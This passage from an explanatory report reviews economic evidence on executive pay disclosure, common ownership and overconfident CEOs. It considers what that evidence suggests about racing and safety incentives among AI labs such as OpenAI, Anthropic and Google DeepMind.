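Bloomfield's evidence on owners is stronger than his evidence on rivals. The disclosure rule changed what outsiders could see without changing how hard it was to motivate a manager, and he found no matching shift in the use of earnings or cash-flow targets. He calls his evidence on rivals' production descriptive. A firm that expects to win customers from its competitors may decide to reward revenue just as those competitors are shrinking, so revenue-based pay would coincide with lower rival production even if no rival had read the contract.

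The results also depend on sorting industries into substitutes and complements, which Bloomfield describes as notoriously difficult, so he used three measures to reduce the chance of error. Most owners did not respond to the rule. Even among the firms with the largest market shares, which had the most to gain, more than four in five did not add revenue pay in the first year.

### Owners who hold shares in competing firms

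An investor with shares in several competitors has a different reason to consider rivals when setting managers' incentives. Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2018) point out that a manager whose pay depends heavily on performance works harder to cut costs. With lower costs, the firm produces more and takes business from its competitors. An investor who also owns shares in those competitors loses part of the gain, and so has less reason to want strong incentives than one who owns only that firm.

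Antón and colleagues report in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* that managers' rewards depend less on their firm's performance when the firm has more common ownership. They compared US firms over time and also used a difference-in-differences design, which checks whether firms that experience a change then diverge from similar firms that don't. The investors don't have to tell anyone to compete less, because they can just leave weak incentives in place when another shareholder would have demanded stronger ones.

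Liang similarly argues that large shareholders discourage head-to-head competition by letting a chief executive's pay rise with the results of competitors in which they also own shares. Aggarwal and Samwick described the same arrangement, but Liang gives a clearer reason for shareholders to want it.

In both accounts, the investor gains because the manager does less damage to the other firms, and would gain even if those firms didn't respond. An owner with a stake in only one firm gains from such restraint only if rivals respond to it. The evidence on common ownership therefore supports the idea that investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic may want less of a race, but it doesn't show whether a cautious leader would slow a competitor, which is what matters to owners with a stake in only one lab.

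Weak incentives also differ from caution. A manager with little to gain from good results may put less effort into everything, including safety work that costs money now and brings benefits later. Common owners affect pay through boards and shareholder votes, which matter less at a lab whose founders already own large stakes. A weaker bonus scheme would barely change what such a founder stood to gain from winning.

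### Overconfident chief executives

Boards of AI labs are more likely to commit themselves through their choice of leader than through the terms of a bonus. Ritz notes that commitments based on a leader's character are plausible but much harder to trace in data than contracts, because companies publish pay schemes but not information about their leaders' temperaments. The closest evidence comes from research on overconfident chief executives.

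Economists usually identify overconfident chief executives by how long they keep their share options. A chief executive's salary, reputation and savings all depend on the same company, so a careful one will cash in options once they have become very valuable. One who keeps them much longer seems to expect the company to do better than other people expect. The measure is indirect, since a chief executive might also keep options because of good private information or to impress investors.

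Galasso and Simcoe (2011), in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, applied this measure to large listed firms between 1980 and 1994. Firms with overconfident chief executives had more patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The result held when they compared the same firm under different leaders, so it can't be explained by some firms always being more inventive and always hiring bold people. It could still arise if boards choose bold leaders because they have already decided to spend more on research.

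*Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh, 2012) covers 1993 to 2003 and adds a second measure of overconfidence, based on press descriptions of each chief executive. Firms with overconfident leaders invested more in innovation, obtained more patents, and got more out of each dollar of research spending. Their share prices were also more volatile. These firms were more innovative only in industries where innovation already mattered, which would include AI.

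Both studies compare firms with their own past or with other firms. Neither measures whether competitors did more or less research after a company appointed an overconfident leader, so they do not test Englmaier's theory that owners hire optimists as a commitment. Galasso and Simcoe did find a stronger effect in more competitive industries, but their explanation does not depend on competitors knowing or caring what the leader is like. They argue that chief executives innovate to prove their ability, and that overconfident ones are more willing to take the risk because they underestimate the chance of failure.

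A study of how rivals respond to a new leader would have to compare what a firm's competitors spent after it appointed a bold leader with what they spent after it appointed an ordinary one. It would also have to account for industry-wide news, because a promising new technology might lead one board to hire an optimist and also lead its competitors to raise their budgets.

### What carries over to AI labs

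The evidence that leaders affect their own organisations probably carries over best to AI labs. In large samples of ordinary companies, those that tied managers' pay to revenue tended to produce more, and those with overconfident chief executives tended to have more patents. Lab leaders have at least as much freedom as the heads of those companies, so a board that appointed a bolder leader could reasonably expect a faster lab. These studies don't show whether the lab would also be less safe, because they measured output, prices, patents and share prices, not how much care a firm took.

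The evidence on how rivals respond is thinner and conflicts. Bloomfield's listed companies seemed to yield a little, while the Berlin students and the players in the 2026 race experiment did not. One possible reason is that companies make production decisions through budgets and committees, whereas a student sees a single opponent earning more and can respond at once. AI labs have committees too, but their best-known leaders have worked together, quarrelled in public and sued each other, so the labs may behave more like the students than the average listed company does.

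An owner can't interpret Bloomfield's 2.6% without knowing whether AI labs belong with the substitutes or the complements, and data on other industries can't settle that. Bloomfield could sort industries into the two groups because their firms had published years of sales and profits. But private labs publish little, and the leading ones have competed for only a few years, with products that change every few months.

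The evidence on disclosure may be more useful for AI labs. In Bloomfield's account, rivals responded to facts about pay that regulators had forced companies to publish and ignored voluntary disclosures. If the same is true of safety, a rival might believe a mandatory, audited report that a lab had slowed down and dismiss a blog post that made the same claim. Nobody has tested this inference from pay to safety.

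There are too few AI labs to repeat these studies on them. Suppose the yearly growth of rival labs' research spending has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which is a guess and may be low. Detecting a response of 2.6 points by the usual statistical standards would then require comparing about 2,000 appointments of unusually tough leaders with 2,000 ordinary ones. Detecting a response of 30 points would require about 16 of each.

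The leading labs have appointed only a handful of leaders since 2023, and each time rivals had other events to react to. For instance, Google put Hassabis in charge soon after the release of ChatGPT, so if competitors had sped up afterwards, nobody could tell whether they were responding to him or to the new market.
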